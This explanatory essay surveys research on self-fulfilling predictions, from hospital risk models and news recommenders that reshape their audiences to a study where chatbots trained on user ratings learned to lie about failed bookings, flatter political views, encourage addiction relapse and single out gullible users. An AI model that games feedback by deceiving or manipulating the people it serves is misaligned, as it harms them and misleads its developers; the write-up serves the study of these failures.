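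A hospital can test for stability by refitting the model to its latest patients and checking whether anything changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is harder to establish because it depends on how other models would perform on the data they would produce if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. At the 60% point, the hospital's records match the model's prediction exactly. But they include no patients whom doctors treated as low-risk, so the hospital cannot learn from them that half of the deaths were avoidable.

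### A better score and more deaths

Hospitals often judge a risk model by how well it ranks patients, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a hospital treats all 200 patients with a disease. A model divides them into a low-risk group of 100, of whom 20 die, and a high-risk group of 100, of whom 50 die. The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital withholds it from anyone with a predicted risk above 40%. But the treatment was helping high-risk patients, and without it 70 in 100 die. The hospital still treats low-risk patients, and 20 in 100 still die.

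Before the change, 70 patients died and 130 survived, which makes 9,100 possible pairs of one death and one survivor. The model ranked 4,000 pairs correctly, because the patient who died was high-risk and the survivor low-risk, and tied on 4,100, because both patients came from the same group. Counting each tie as half, the AUC was (4,000 + 2,050)/9,100, or about 0.66. After the change, there are 90 deaths and 110 survivors, making 9,900 pairs. The model ranks 5,600 correctly and ties on 3,700, so the AUC rises to (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900, or about 0.75, and the model looks better even though 20 more patients have died.

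*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medically plausible case of this kind. A medical center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model relies on how fast the tumor is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, but these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy. The center therefore treats patients who gain little and turns away those who would have benefited, which widens the survival gap between the two groups.

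A model's AUC can also fall when its use helps patients. If the hospital in the worked example had previously treated nobody, it would have seen death rates of 20% in the low-risk group and 70% in the high-risk group. If it then used the model to give the treatment to the high-risk group, twenty fewer people would die, but the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw the model.

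Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Policy before the model | Policy with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

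In every row, only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in AUC means either that the high-risk group is doing worse or that the low-risk group is doing better. One has to know which group's treatment changed to interpret the AUC.

These results assume two groups of patients, a previous policy that treated everyone alike, and a patient mix that stays the same. To test whether the problem occurs only in extreme conditions, the researchers calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many simulated combinations of risk and treatment effect. Some harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment even when treatment effects were ordinary and the treatment was beneficial on average. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem can occur in realistic conditions, but they don't measure how many hospitals have it.

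### Why recalibration doesn't help

A hospital might instead monitor calibration, which means checking whether patients given a particular risk of death die at that rate. In the worked example, the model predicted a 50% risk for the high-risk group and 70% died, so this check would have raised an alarm.

It would also have raised an alarm in the opposite example, where the model predicted 70% and treatment reduced deaths to 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, treatment either stayed the same or makes no difference. A model that passes both checks has therefore had no effect on outcomes, and the hospital gains nothing by using it to choose treatments.

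The common response to a failed check is to retrain the model. In the harmful example, the retrained model predicts a 70% risk for the high-risk group. That is above the 40% cutoff, so the hospital still withholds treatment and 70% of the group still die. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, so it passes the check, but twenty extra deaths continue to occur among every 200 patients.

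A cutoff can also make an early mistake permanent. If the hospital withheld treatment only when the predicted risk of death was above 60%, a correct prediction of 50% would mean that patients kept getting treated. But if the first estimate came from a small, unlucky sample and put the risk at 65%, the hospital would withhold treatment, 70% of patients would die, and all later records would appear to justify the decision. Both 50% and 70% are therefore stable predictions.

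*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital might reasonably refuse this costly and risky therapy to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. If a model predicts that patients who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. If the machines later improve enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

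The loss of information matters even if the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which only change how it comes about. An operative prophecy might lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died despite it. The prediction does no harm, but the patient's death looks like one that treatment would have prevented, so doctors can't learn from it whether they were right.

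One proposed remedy, discussed in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves the model with less data to learn from. The remedy also can't help with a group that nobody treats any more, since earlier predictions influenced every recent outcome in that group. For those patients, the hospital would need older records, or records from places where doctors treated such patients despite a poor prognosis.

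### Calibration for any response

The convergence theorem for retraining requires outcomes to change gradually as the model changes, and treatment cutoffs violate that condition. Perdomo's 2025 result on randomized forecasts doesn't need the condition, provided that predictions affect only patients' outcomes and not their recorded features. The method also doesn't require knowledge of how outcomes respond to predictions.

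It builds on existing algorithms that make predictions one at a time, such as K29. For each new patient, K29 takes a candidate prediction p and adds up the errors of its earlier predictions, where each error is the outcome minus the prediction. Errors get more weight if the patient was similar and the prediction was close to p. A positive total means that predictions near p have been too low for similar patients. The algorithm then searches for a p that makes the total zero. If the total is positive for every p, it predicts 100%, and if the total is negative for every p, it predicts 0%.

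After n patients, the hospital has n prediction rules, one from each round. For each future patient, it picks one of these rules at random and uses its prediction. In Perdomo's proof, the error on each chosen test, such as whether predictions are right on average for older patients, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of patients halves it. Finding predictions that do well on these tests is about as easy as it would be if the predictions didn't influence outcomes.

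The same paper shows that passing suitable tests makes a predictor performatively stable under squared error. The method therefore has the same weakness as stable models. Perdomo demonstrates this with an artificial example that has no patient features. The true probability is one percentage point higher if the announced probability is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A predictor can pass the tests as in the Covid example, by switching at random between 50% and slightly more.

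If the event is death, about half of the patients die under this predictor, and its squared error is about 0.25, which no alternative exceeds. Predicting either 0% or 100% would have reduced the error to 0.01, but 1% of the patients would have died in the first case and 99% in the second. So a calibrated predictor can still lead to a needlessly bad outcome, and minimizing the error does not distinguish the best outcome from the worst.

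### Learning from a sample that reacts

Institutions usually try a model on a small scale before adopting it everywhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask in *Performative Learning Theory* how much institutions can learn from such a trial when both the people in the sample and the wider population react to the predictions. Their main example is an employment agency that predicts which job seekers will remain unemployed and sends those at highest risk to training courses. If the courses work, the people predicted to remain unemployed find jobs, which makes the predictions wrong.

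The researchers prove upper limits on how much worse a model can perform in the population than in the sample. These limits depend on the proportion of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions. As the agency helps more people, its guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere becomes weaker.

In the worst case, the sample and the population react to the predictions in opposite ways. In a hospital chain, for example, doctors at the pilot site might act in ways that make the predictions come true, while doctors elsewhere act in ways that make them wrong. The model's accuracy in the pilot would then be a misleading guide to its accuracy at the other hospitals.

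To illustrate the size of these limits, Rodemann and colleagues used German labor market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. They treated these changes as reactions to a model, because historical records of predictions are rarely available. They then fitted a standard statistical model to the changed data and calculated, with 95% confidence, that its logarithmic loss would be at most about 0.3 higher in the population than in the sample. Sampling uncertainty accounted for 0.01 of that bound, and the reactions accounted for the other 0.29.

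That guarantee is weak. Giving everyone a 50% chance produces a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so an extra 0.3 could remove much of a model's advantage over a coin toss. In a second exercise with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated sending between 1% and 50% of them to courses that always led to a job. The limit became looser as that share rose. Both exercises calculate the worst case the theory permits and do not measure how much performance a deployed model lost.

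They advise an agency that knows little about the form of the reaction to keep the model it fitted before anyone reacted, instead of constantly retraining it. This gives the strongest guarantee, and the agency can tighten it by using later data to estimate how many people react. However, a strong guarantee doesn't ensure that the original model will perform best.

### Randomizing the predictions

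All of this assumes that the hospital knows its predictions affect outcomes. Finding out whether they do is difficult because patients with high predicted risks are usually sicker. If 70% of them die, compared with 20% of the others, the difference may come from the illness, the doctors' response to the prediction, or both.

Recording the predictions is necessary but may not be enough. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that the effect of a prediction generally can't be separated from the effect of the patient's features if the model always gives the same prediction to patients with the same features. The records then contain no matching patients with different predictions to compare. The two effects can be separated if the predictions include some randomness. This may also be possible if the model gives only a few distinct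 predictions, such as "high" and "low". Patients just above and just below the cutoff are then almost alike, so a sudden difference between their outcomes suggests that the prediction caused it.

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose creating the randomness deliberately, before anyone trains or deploys a model. For each case, a coin toss decides whether the prediction is positive or negative. People act on the prediction as usual, and the researchers then use a standard statistical test to compare the two groups' outcomes. Because chance determined the predictions, the groups should otherwise be alike.

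They also derive how many cases each group needs. If the event happens at rate a after a negative prediction and rate b after a positive one, the number is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For the high-risk patients in the worked example, with death rates of 50% and 70%, this gives about 46 patients per group. If the rates were 50% and 52%, it would be about 4,800.

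Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula puts the average test result exactly at the threshold, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half of the time. Roughly twice as many patients would give an 80% chance of finding it. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that a given number of cases cannot reliably separate. In their simulations, these regions shrank as the groups grew, but even 10,000 cases per group were not enough to detect very small effects.

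The researchers knew of no dataset made for studying this question, so they tried the method on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. The site had randomly placed recommended items at the left, center or right of the page. The researchers treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Across the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's section (p = 0.87).

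They then drew smaller random samples to see how often the test reached the same conclusion. In the men's data, it detected an effect in 5% of samples of 1,000, 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. The effect was tiny and clicks were rare. When the researchers discarded most of the non-clicks to balance the data, the detection rate in samples of 1,000 rose to 23%. In the women's data, the test reported an effect in at most about 4% of the original samples, close to the error rate the researchers had chosen. However, their only evidence that no effect existed there came from the same test. An item's position on a page is also a loose substitute for a prediction about a person.

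In a hospital, the method would mean giving doctors random risk scores, which might be unethical if doctors relied on the scores to withhold treatment. The simplest version of the method can also miss effects that differ between patients. If a high score leads to better care for some patients and worse care for others, the average death rate may not change.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial instead, to test whether patients are better off when the hospital uses the model. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. Nobody receives a sham prediction, and changes over time affect both groups equally. In the worked example, researchers would find a death rate of 45% with the model and 35% without it.

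## A news recommender changes its audience

Retraining the hospital's risk model changed what happened to patients, but it never favored one model over another because of the changes that model had caused. Some training methods do, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the first published tests for identifying them.

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news site whose recommender predicts what visitors will click on. The site's audience can become easier to predict because readers with unusual tastes leave, or because those who stay grow more interested in the topics they keep seeing, which changes what they click on. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a good collision-warning system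 leaves fewer collisions to predict.

In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause a shift is "present" if the shift would improve the system's score. It is "revealed" if the training method would teach a learner with enough capacity and experience to cause the shift more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner does cause the shift more often than chance. A weak recommender may not pursue an incentive that its training reveals, so its good behavior doesn't guarantee that a stronger successor will behave well.

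### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that they could expect learners to pursue any revealed incentive. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two numbers, A and B, each drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for A, the next B is exactly zero.

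Suppose A and B both have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for A raises the average error on A from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on B in the next round. A learner that keeps doing this has an average total error of only about 1.25 per round.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the numbers just drawn, without accounting for how the predictions affect the next B. On average, this pushes the prediction for A towards zero.

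The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel by gradient descent. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for A scores well because its B has become easy to predict, so the procedure copies it. Learners trained this way often failed the test, even though the penalty for errors had not changed. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain such an outlier, and when the intervals were short, which gave the outer loop more chances to select.

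The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learners on the current reward alone, so the intended behavior was to defect. Cooperating gives up reward now to gain more in later rounds, like a recommender showing readers a dull article now to make them more predictable next month.

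A standard reinforcement learning method also passed this test, and population-based training again caused failures, even when selection followed every round, which might seem too short a period to reward investing in the future. The likely reason is that a learner's behavior is correlated across rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and earns 0, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so the procedure tends to copy cooperators.

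Two control experiments supported this account. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval. Learners cooperated when the interval covered several rounds but not when it covered only one.

The other control had no outer loop. Its learner used Q-learning, keeping an average of the rewards that had followed each move and usually choosing the move with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. Whenever defecting had the higher average, the learner tended to defect several times in a row, and every defection after the first earned −0.5, which lowered that average again. The failures in those 10 runs depended on a contrived starting point that included an artificial memory of a bad round of defection. Without that kind of start, the learner always came to defect.

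### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that prevents learners from benefiting from their own influence. With ten learners, the developer makes ten copies of the environment and puts one learner in each. After every round, each learner moves to the next copy, and the learner in the last copy moves to the first. Each learner returns to a given copy after ten rounds. If selection happens more often than every ten rounds, no learner can benefit from its own earlier actions before the next selection.

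In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator now gives its extra point to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor. The cooperator's own reward depends on what another learner did in the previous round, and defecting always adds half a point to it.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, and it stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. It worked less well in small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

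### The simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round, one reader arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. That type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic grows slightly.

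The researchers designed the simulation so that any recommender would change its audience, then tested whether an outer loop of population-based training would increase the effect. Over 20 trials, this training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

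An accurate recommender might change its readers more under any training method, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with population-based training caused larger shifts than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller shifts when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive, although the simulation is crude. The pattern held as long as the types of reader were about equally common at the start and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

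Context swapping did not help here. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies differ only in the last move, and defecting earns the most immediate reward in all of them. The copies of the news site started with identical readers, but each developed a different audience, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another. Swapping mainly hampered learning when used without population-based training, and made no significant difference to the amount of change when used with it.

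Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping reduced the drift in readers' interests at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift became larger than it would have been without swapping.

### Four routes to steering

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), which proposes scoring forecasters against one another, lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even if nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions. One is selection among competing systems, which Hudson says includes economic competition. The market could therefore act as the outer loop if recommenders that shape their audiences drive out those that don't.

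A model might also search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, as the AI did in the bank-run example. Or a model trained only on historical data might start to steer outcomes after deployment, once it can tell that its predictions affect them. Finally, Hudson suggests that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training. Hudson presents all four routes as possibilities, and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues mainly concern selection. Context swapping would not help with a model that behaves well in training and changes after deployment.

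### Training for long-term engagement

A platform that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over a long period doesn't need any of these indirect routes, because a recommendation that changes a reader's tastes is credited with the clicks that follow. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

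Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Showing partisan readers an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they say the rule greatly simplifies the phenomenon.

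Showing this reader a right-wing article at first loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing articles follow, the recommender still gains clicks overall as long as the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than two percentage points.

The recommender learned this strategy through Q-learning. With a left-wing reader, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the reader's side, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed centrists centrist articles, since nothing it showed them would change their preferences. It used the same strategy with types of reader that were not in its training.

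A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the source with the best record. So the platform would have lost little by avoiding deliberate polarization, but repeated training runs still produced the polarizing strategy.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate such effects before deploying a recommender. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how their preferences would change under the new recommender.

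It measures engagement by how well the chosen items match three sets of preferences: users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random. The third set stands in for how preferences would have changed naturally. The company can also add the second and third measures to the training reward, which penalizes a recommender for moving users away from those preferences.

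The researchers tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, which gave the recommender a reason to move them there. They trained recommenders for either immediate or long-term engagement:

| Training goal | Match with current preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
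| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement produced the best match with current preferences, but users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company funded by advertising would be reluctant to accept.

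The figures in the table rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with their learned model of the users instead, the penalized recommender still scored far higher than the unpenalized one. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total on the three measures, putting it at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

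### Removing the credit for influence

Farquhar and colleagues don't penalize changes in preferences. Their method, a path-specific objective, gives the recommender no credit for causing them. Let Z(a) be the interests that readers would develop after recommendation a, and let U(a, Z) be the clicks that follow from a if readers have interests Z. Ordinary training maximizes U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective is

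U(a, Z(d)),

where d is a default, such as a random recommendation. Since Z(d) does not depend on a, the recommender cannot raise its score by changing readers' interests. It still gets credit for earning their loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a legitimate result of good service.

They illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the developer calculates the agent's reward as though the person will stay put, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. But it takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

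On the simulated news site, three versions of this method slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. The method therefore protects people only if unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove.

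The method also requires a good simulation of readers because, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't show how many clicks a recommendation would have received from people whose interests had developed differently.

### Changes that people welcome

A recommender that left everybody's preferences alone would not be ideal either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly object to rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of a user's preferences, because if the user independently becomes interested in politics, the system will keep showing them very little of it.

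The objection is strongest against using users' initial preferences as the standard. Comparing users' preferences with those they would have developed under random recommendations allows for some change, but a random feed is not a natural way to encounter news. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would prefer to compare them with the preferences users would develop if they could consider all the available content themselves. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random recommendations instead, and they accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless recommenders.

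The objection applies less to path-specific objectives because they do not penalize change. If the developer updates the default at each decision, the recommender can also respond to a reader's new interests, just as the agent used the short route after the accident. Krueger and colleagues likewise prefer a recommender that has no incentive to change preferences, rather than one that has an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds. But a recommender with neither incentive will not prevent harmful changes in its readers.

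### How far a platform can move its users

All of these results about preferences come from simulations with built-in rules for how people change. Field experiments have measured something narrower, which is how much a platform can change what people do by rearranging what they see.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). For a population of N users and a set of actions that the platform could take, performative power is

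P = the maximum over actions a of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and zₐ(u)],

where the sum runs over all users u, z(u) is what user u does now, and zₐ(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action a. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under suitable conditions, the most a platform can gain by steering is proportional to P. A platform with no performative power can improve its predictions only by learning. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch.

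Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. *Performative Power* uses an example from an earlier study of search advertising, in which showing an ad in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, about 21% of the second position's click rate.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on search engines, run without the companies' help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly chose, for each search, whether and how to rearrange the results before the page appeared. Over five months, the researchers collected about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had ads or shopping boxes, the combined loss of clicks was 66%. The effect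 of position was larger on Bing, but participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and the site was among the top two results for 70% of those visits. To allow for a weaker effect in second place, they reduce the 66% by a fifth. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The 80% is close to a figure from the European Commission's antitrust case against Google, but the 70% is only an assumption.

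These experiments show that a platform can redirect a large share of clicks at once, but not that it can change what people want. Someone who clicks on whatever is at the top may have the same interests afterwards. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Lack of access makes it harder to measure how a news recommender changes its audience. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the large social media platforms as "walled gardens" where outside researchers have had little opportunity to run field experiments. Many have relied instead on surveys, mock-ups of platforms and simulated users, some of them now powered by generative AI. The platforms run their own experiments, but outsiders often don't know how the platforms design or use them.

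## A chatbot is trained on its users' ratings

Chatbot developers can ask users directly what they like by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, whereas most recommenders have to infer it from clicks. Developers usually pay annotators to judge replies for training, but users' ratings are free and may reflect more closely what customers want. These ratings are also gameable feedback, meaning that a model can raise them by influencing users in harmful ways. A user might reward a reply that flatters them, hides a failure or encourages them to do something they will later regret.

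Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated user ratings to test whether the chatbots would learn to manipulate or deceive users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025).

### Repeated training on simulated ratings

Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another copy of the model usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, so 160 conversations would give ten of each.

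The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. It suits user ratings because it doesn't need two replies to the same message, and users normally rate only one. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. They covered 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations, in four classes:

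- **Therapy-talk:** users describe a problem such as addiction or anger, and want approval for harmful behavior.
- **Booking-assistance:** users want to book something, but the booking tool always fails and only the model sees the error message.
- **Action-advice:** users are unsure whether to do something risky.
- **Political-questions:** users ask for an opinion in a way that reveals their own.

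In the first set of experiments, every user gave gameable feedback, and the ratings rose in all four classes:

| Class | Sub-environments | Mean rating before training | Mean rating after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 4.30 | 8.61 | To encourage the harmful behavior |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2.91 | 8.28 | To lie about the booking or avoid mentioning the error |
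| Action-advice | 8 | 8.35 | 9.50 | To play down the risks |
| Political-questions | 4 | 6.76 | 9.62 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved appropriately, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, the trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea.

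Some of these habits carried over to tasks the models were not trained on. A model trained only on giving action advice also lied consistently about bookings, which raised its mean rating on booking tasks from 2.91 to 7.68.

### Advice that changes what the user does

In the action-advice class, the model's reply can affect what the user does next, and the result affects a later rating. In one conversation, a transplant patient is thinking of skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. After the model replies, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimates how likely the patient is to skip the dose. The simulation then uses that estimate to randomly determine whether the patient skips it.

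A user who takes the risk returns to report a good experience. The model replies again, and its reward is the average rating across the conversation. Let r(a) be the rating for the first piece of advice, a, and let P(a) be the probability that the user takes the risk after receiving it. If the later rating is H when the user takes the risk and L otherwise, the expected reward is

½[r(a) + P(a)H + (1 − P(a))L].

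P(a) plays the same role as the response function in the bank-run example, except that people respond to advice instead of a forecast. Suppose H is 9.5 and L is 8. Advice that raises the chance of taking the risk from 30% to 80% raises the expected later rating from 8.45 to 9.20. The model therefore gains from giving that advice even if the user rates it up to 0.75 points lower at first.

The trained model told the transplant patient that missing one dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped it and reported feeling free, and the model congratulated them. If the patient's body had rejected the organ weeks later, the ratings would not have changed, because the conversation had already ended.

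Training greatly increased how often users took the risk they were considering. The mean rating was already high, so it rose by only 1.15 points, the smallest gain of the four classes. A developer who watched only the ratings would have seen little sign of the change in users' behavior.

In the paper's 2024 preprint, Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because the harmful choice reliably leads to a good experience. Some real first-time gamblers lose money immediately and would blame the chatbot. The researchers suggest that a model might learn which users are likely to have a good experience at first and encourage only them.

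### Pleasing users and changing them

The four classes differ in what has to change for the rating to rise. In political-questions, the model only has to say what the user already wants to hear. The same is true in therapy-talk. Following the advice could seriously harm the user, but the user rates the reply immediately, before any harm occurs.

When the model lies in booking-assistance, the user believes the lie and rates the model on that basis. Only action-advice rewards the model for changing the user's circumstances, much as the bank-run forecast improved its score by making a run more likely.

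A model could also get higher ratings in future by changing a user's values or tastes. Williams and colleagues called their results "feedback gaming" because they thought "feedback tampering" implied such deeper and more lasting changes. The model had only one or two turns in each conversation, which left little opportunity for lasting change. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

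These differences affect how easily a developer can detect the problem. A careful reader can often recognize flattery from the conversation alone. To find out whether advice changed someone's circumstances, the developer would need to know what the person did next and what they would have done without the advice.

### Singling out susceptible users

Realistically, not everyone seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of users. Some still rewarded approval of harmful behavior, while the others preferred appropriate advice.

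At the start of each conversation, the model received notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving appropriately with the rest.

The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the model offered to help him explore its causes. When they described him as thinking the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

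The mean ratings show what the model gained by treating the two groups differently. The last column combines these ratings for a population in which 2% of users are susceptible.

| Model | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with only susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

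A model that encouraged everyone's harmful behavior would get very low ratings from this population. The model improved its ratings from both groups by distinguishing between users. The higher ratings from susceptible users added only about 0.04 points to the overall average, so a developer would have had almost no warning from that average.

The model also learned to target susceptible users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible, and the researchers replaced that description with other clues. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the model more cautious at first.

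The model could also identify susceptible users from the way they wrote, without any notes. When both groups' opening messages were the same, it could still use their replies to its first message, but it made more mistakes. In the versions with the weakest clues, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% for other users.

### Why standard tests missed it

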